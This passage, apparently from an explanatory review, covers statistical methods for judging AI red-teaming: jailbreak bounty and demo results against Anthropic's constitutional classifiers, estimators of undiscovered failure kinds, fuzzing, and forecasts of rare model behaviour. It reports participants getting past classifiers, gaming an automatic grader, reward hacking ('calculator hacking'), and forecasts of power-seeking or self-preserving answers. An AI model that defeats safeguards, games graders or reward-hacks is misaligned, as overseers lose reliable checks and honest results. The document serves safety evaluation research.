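| Random tenth of the queries from a human red-teaming programme | 14% | 0.5% |

Both sets show a large benefit from the classifiers, but the rates without classifiers differ by a factor of six. In both rows, the model without classifiers is a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary safety training. How the prompts were selected probably explains much of the difference. For the synthetic set, the researchers discarded prompts that failed even against a model with no safety training. They didn't filter the human queries in this way, and a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of them. The topics,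 classifiers and grading thresholds also differed.

### What the bounty found

The human queries came from a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate, partly from self-reported hours, that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

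The number of successes is zero, nine or many more, depending on how success is defined. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level of detail. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, and four answered the hardest. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

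One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because a deployment error had let part of an answer through after the classifier flagged it. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but in a test of the whole system the count would have been one. On the other hand, the researchers believe that the automatic grader greatly overstated how useful many high-scoring answers were, and that participants had mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers.

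The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so the zero applies to a system too restrictive to release.

### The public demo

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a classifier-guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. It reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

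These four successes are 1.2% of participants and about one per 75,000 interactions. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count may leave out those who failed it, and the success rate among everyone who tried may be lower than 1.2%. Anthropic notes that the demo was easier than a real attack because participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader and the company didn't update the classifiers when someone found a weakness. The grader made mistakes, but a rerun would have changed only 0.26% of its results.

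Finding no universal jailbreaks in the bounty and one in the demo doesn't show which system was stronger. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, on average once per 3,700 hours, a programme of 4,720 hours would still find none about 28% of the time.

### The newer versions

The later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compares four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. These are attacks that get a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals in the table are calculated as if each discovery were an independent chance event.

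| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

The rates fall in the expected direction, but the intervals overlap widely. If the production system were no better than the previous generation, a comparison of this size would still find at most one vulnerability in it about 15% of the time.

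For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics, which probably helped them. It stopped deducting queries from a limited credit. If participants then sent more queries per idea, the rate per query would fall even if the classifiers had not improved. The production system's low refusal rate is firmer evidence of progress, because Anthropic measured it on live traffic. The system refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the improved system in the 2025 paper.

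### What "none found" supports

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate as high as one discovery per 580 hours, and the bounty's 4,720 hours are compatible with one per 1,600. Both figures assume that every hour has the same independent chance of success, but people learn from earlier attempts, and one exceptional participant may achieve more than a hundred others. If we count people instead of hours, the lack of any success among 183 active participants is compatible with up to 1.6% of similar people being able to find a universal jailbreak.

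The results support the claim that a universal jailbreak was hard to find for these participants, rewards and questions, but they don't show that none existed. For example, no participant in the two-stage system's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

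## Estimating the failures red-teaming did not find

A red team's list of failures does not show how many other kinds of failure exist, how likely the next test is to reveal one, or how often failures will occur once people use the model. A model might have thousands of undiscovered kinds of failure that are too rare for any user to encounter, or a single undiscovered kind that users encounter every day.

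Ecologists have long worked on the first two questions. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would bring. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) treats the two questions as the extreme cases of Corbet's. An endless trip would reveal every remaining species. For a trip that ended after one butterfly, the question would be how likely that butterfly was to belong to a new species.

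### Kinds seen once and kinds seen twice

Suppose a red team draws 1,000 test prompts at random and sorts the resulting failures into 40 kinds. Twelve kinds occurred once, six occurred twice and the other 22 occurred more often. Let f1 be the number of kinds seen once and f2 the number seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind, is

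discovery probability ≈ f1 / tests = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

To see why, suppose that each of the 1,000 tests in turn had been run last. Only the 12 tests with one-off failures, or 1.2%, would have revealed a kind of failure that the other 999 had not. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and gave Alan Turing most of the credit. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

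The ecologist's estimate of how many kinds remain, due to Anne Chao, also uses the kinds seen twice:

unseen kinds ≥ f1² / (2 × f2) = 144 / 12 = 12

If a kind of failure occurs λ times on average in 1,000 tests, the probabilities that it occurs zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Here, half as many kinds occurred twice as occurred once, so λ is about 1, and the number of unseen kinds should be about the same as the number seen once, which is 12. This estimate would be correct on average if all the rare kinds were equally common. In practice, unseen kinds tend to be rarer than those seen once, so there are probably more than 12 of them. The red team has therefore found at most about 40 of 52 kinds, or 77%.

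Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives a formula for what further testing would reveal. With f0 as the estimated number of unseen kinds and n as the number of tests so far,

new kinds in m more tests ≈ f0 × [1 − (1 − f1 / (n × f0 + f1))^m]

Another 1,000 random tests should reveal seven or eight new kinds and lower the discovery probability to about 0.4%.

These figures are uncertain because they depend on a few rare events. If one of the kinds seen twice had been seen only once, f1 would be 13 and f2 would be 5, and the estimate of unseen kinds would rise from 12 to 17. The standard error of the discovery probability is roughly √(f1 + 2 × f2) / n, or 0.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.2% under a normal approximation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds however common or rare the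 kinds are, but its 95% margin for 1,000 tests is 16 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 tests.

### How the definition of a kind changes the estimates

Both estimates are sensitive to how reviewers group failures into kinds. The table shows how the estimates change if reviewers merge eight of the kinds seen once into four pairs, because each pair exploits the same weakness, or if they split four of the kinds seen twice, because in each, one failure was in English and the other in Spanish.

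| Grouping | Kinds found | f1 | f2 | Discovery probability | Unseen kinds, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 36 | 4 | 10 | 0.4% | 1 |
| Original | 40 | 12 | 6 | 1.2% | 12 |
| Split | 44 | 20 | 2 | 2.0% | 100 |

The 1,000 tests and the model's answers are identical in all three rows. If 200 of the tests failed, the discovery probability would be 20%, the same as the failure rate, if reviewers counted every failure as its own kind, and zero if they counted all failures as one kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the first extreme. It applies the Good-Turing estimate to units of text grouped by the words they share. With a fine grouping, nearly every unit was its own kind, so the estimated chance of finding a new kind stayed close to 100%.

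An evaluator therefore has to set the grouping rules before counting, and a discovery probability means little without them. The failure rate, 20% in this example, is the same under any grouping.

Mistakes by the judge matter too, because a false alarm often looks like a new kind of failure. Ten false alarms, each unlike any other recorded failure, would raise f1 from 12 to 22, the discovery probability to 2.2% and the estimate of unseen kinds to 40. As with success rates, rereading the tests behind the kinds seen only once would catch these errors but not the failures that the judge missed. Böhme makes the same point about software, where any statistical guarantee covers only the types of error that the checking tool can detect.

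### Counting species of program behaviour

Software testers often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to another program and watches for crashes. After a week without a crash, the fuzzer's operator would like to know how likely a crash still is. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as a problem of species discovery. Each input corresponds to an animal, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether it crashes the program.

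This definition also gives harmless inputs a species, so the method is useful even before any crash has occurred. The first crash would be a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species. A red team could do the same by sorting all of a model's responses into kinds, including the harmless ones, though the result would depend heavily on how the responses were sorted.

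Böhme illustrates the method with a week-long run of AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on a library that decodes JPEG images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Discovery probability | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL's display shows how many paths it has found and when it found the last one, but it doesn't estimate how many remain. At 24 hours, the last discovery was only 31 seconds old, which might have persuaded an operator to continue, although the average wait for the next one was about 15 minutes. After a week and 973 million inputs, AFL had found 5,392 paths and no crashes, and the estimated total was 5,408. The figures at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370, which is 18% higher. A single estimate from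 Chao's formula can be too high, even though the formula is meant to give a lower bound.

Böhme then ran a version of AFL ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours each time. For four programs, the estimated total came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours. For the other two, it took 48 hours. The true totals were unknown, so the "final value" was the same formula's estimate at 100 hours. The experiment therefore shows that the estimates stabilized, but not whether they were accurate.

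Böhme considers the estimated totals for the two slower programs too low, because these programs have many rare paths, some much rarer than others. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the estimated share of paths found fell from 93% at 48 hours to 89% at 100 hours, even though the fuzzer had found more paths in between. For an XML library, the fuzzer had found an average of 7,656 paths after 100 hours, an estimated 66% of the total. When Böhme extended those runs to 800 hours, the average rose to 10,846, already close to the total that the earlier estimate implied.

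### A bound on what users will encounter

A fuzzer's discovery probability describes the inputs that the fuzzer generates, which may be very different from what people type. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same formula to defects that people find when they try a product before its release. Their proposed upper bound on the chance that a user will encounter a defect that testing missed is s / n, where n is the total number of times testers encountered a defect and s is the number of defects they encountered exactly once.

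The method rests on the cautious assumption that every defect seen once belongs to an endless supply of very rare defects that each appear at most once. Some may instead be moderately common defects that happened to come up only once, so on average the assumption can only overstate the probability of the unseen defects. It needs no estimate of how many defects exist or which features people use most, because the counts already reflect how many users reach each defect.

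The overstatement is small, however. A result quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* implies that it averages at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 encounters, which is much less than the random error. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the bound on simulated data with 20 equally common defects:

| Encounters | Average bound | Average true chance | Samples where the bound held |
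|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 or 50 encounters, the bound was too low in more than four samples out of ten. The bound held in 89% of the samples in the last row mainly because about 89% of them had already revealed all 20 defects, so the true chance of encountering a new one was zero. It must have failed in nearly all the others, because a single hidden defect accounts for 5% of encounters, and a bound of 5% would require five defects seen exactly once. The average sample had fewer than one. Someone making a single release decision therefore needs to add a margin for sampling error, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also suggest.

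Every draw in the simulation hit a defect, so the result is a chance per encounter with a defect. To get a chance per user, n has to include the users who had no problems. If 100,000 users reported 1,000 encounters, at most one each, 12 defects seen only once would give 1.2% per encounter but 0.012% per user.

The data also have to record every encounter, as automatic crash reports do. A public bug tracker that lists each defect once would make every defect look as if it had occurred only once and give a bound of 100%. The bound applies only to the version tested. If a common defect stops most users at the first screen, fixing it will expose them to any defects on the second. The same could happen with an AI agent that usually fails early in a task, since a fix would let it reach steps that nobody has tested.

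### When the search learns from its results

The formulas assume that tests are independent random draws from one fixed source, which is rarely true of red-teaming. If the red team in the example had followed up each of its 12 one-off failures with a few successful variations, f1 would have fallen to zero. The estimated discovery probability would then have been zero too, although the team had learned nothing about other kinds of failure. If a team avoids repeating itself, the estimate can be too high, because most of its findings stay one-offs even when few kinds remain undiscovered.

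Fuzzers also have this problem. AFL, for example, keeps the inputs that reach new code and mutates them further. In Böhme's tests, the number of known paths sometimes levelled off for hours and then jumped. This can happen when the fuzzer happens to generate a value that a file format requires at the start of every file, which lets it reach a whole new region of the program. Böhme found that the errors shrank as testing continued, but his fuzzer ran tens of millions of tests in half a day. A human red team runs far fewer, so it can't count on its errors shrinking in the same way.

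The simplest fix is to keep the search adaptive and check its results with a separate random sample. Suppose a red team finishes listing the kinds of failure it has found, then runs 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a stated source. If three of them produce a kind of failure that isn't on the list, then unlisted kinds occur on about 0.3% of prompts from that source, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.8%. This works however the team built its list, because only the final sample has to be random.

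Another option is to count people or sessions instead of attempts. Eriksson points out that different days of catching butterflies may be independent even though butterflies caught on the same day are not. Likewise, one red-teamer's attempts depend on one another, but 50 people who don't share notes may give 50 independent sets of findings. If 12 kinds of failure were each found by only one person, the next person should find about 12 / 50 = 0.24 new kinds on average. The estimate applies only to people recruited in the same way, and it doesn't account for someone who discovers a great many kinds at once. Eriksson gives the extreme example of a place where all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either every species or none.

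Turing's estimator also has versions for data in which each draw depends on the previous one, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*. Red-teamers usually remember more than their last attempt, so these versions may not be enough.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks probability during the search itself. Eshra and colleagues define a source of random prompts by turning random numbers into words from another model's vocabulary. They then use subset simulation, the method behind SCARCE, to move in stages towards prompts that cause worse behaviour. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often 12 models would produce extremely long answers, and how often ten of them would repeat themselves endlessly. The probabilities varied considerably with the choice of vocabulary model. Eshra and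 colleagues warn that the probabilities apply to these artificial prompts, not to how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

To estimate how often a model will fail in use, evaluators need test prompts that resemble what users will send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI do this by replaying real ChatGPT conversations. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that fail is the forecast failure rate.

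Researchers forecast misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 without looking at the results from its release, and made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, replayed conversations gave better estimates in six of nine categories than prompts chosen for their difficulty. The estimates from replayed conversations were not significantly better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

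The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real product, such as tools that behave differently, and think better engineering could fix them. The same grader measured both the forecasts and the actual rates, so comparing them wouldn't reveal misbehaviour that the grader consistently overlooks.

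Replaying also becomes impractical for very rare failures. In one test, Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour with a rate of at least about 0.003%. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 answers with no cases. A failure at that rate would still occur 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that never happen during testing. A language model's answers vary at random, so a query that gets a refusal nearly every time may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It measures how close each query came to causing a failure, even if none did.

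Suppose an evaluator measures this probability for 1,000 queries. The method uses only the ten highest values, which show how quickly risk rises from the top 1 in 100 queries to the top 1 in 1,000. It converts each probability p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record, describes how the highest values in a large sample behave. For one common type of distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

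log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to rarer queries. The effect is easiest to see with round numbers:

| Query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

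The number of zeros halves from eight to four between the measured rows, so the method predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in queries. None of the 1,000 test queries is likely to cause a failure, but the riskiest of 100,000 queries would cause a failure in one of every ten attempts.

The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen risk level and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. That chance can be high even if each query carries little risk, because small risks add up over many queries.

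### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries, then forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly without generating thousands of answers.

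The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

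They also ran a smaller test in which the model wrote full answers and any answer with a telltale keyword counted as harmful. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would get a harmful answer more than half the time. In a third set of tests, they varied the instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

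These tests extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would extend it by six, and nobody can check the result before release. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test cases where the sources differ, such as when attackers change their approach after seeing the model's answers.

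### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts labelled as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the result was too low by a factor of about 60.

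They trace the errors to three causes. The first is chance, because the line is fitted to only ten scores, and this usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The second is that the true relationship may be curved, which can cause an error in either direction. The third is that later queries may include a rare and risky kind that the test set happened to lack, which makes the forecast too low. This can happen even if both sets come from the same source. If 1.2% of all queries are of kinds absent from the test set, a million queries will include 12,000 of them, and the fitted line may give no information about their risk.

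This third cause may explain why Jones and colleagues had better results. They generated all the queries for a substance from the same instructions, so their test sets were probably less likely to miss an important kind of query than a sample of real users' prompts would be.

Other researchers have worked on measuring elicitation probabilities more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query and uses these estimates to forecast the risk of unseen ones. The forecasts were reliable on a set of 7,725 queries, but the set consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, and the unseen part was only about twice the size of the test part. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives a method for estimating the probability of individual rare events and suggests using its results as inputs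 to the forecast by Jones and colleagues.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make its risks easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The method needs a large set of scored prompts, and the largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

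Training can make a forecast accurate by raising the risk to match it, so a predictable model isn't necessarily safe. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by blocking changes that would increase a prompt's risk score. When they trained the password model without this safeguard and with a fixed split of the prompts, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.
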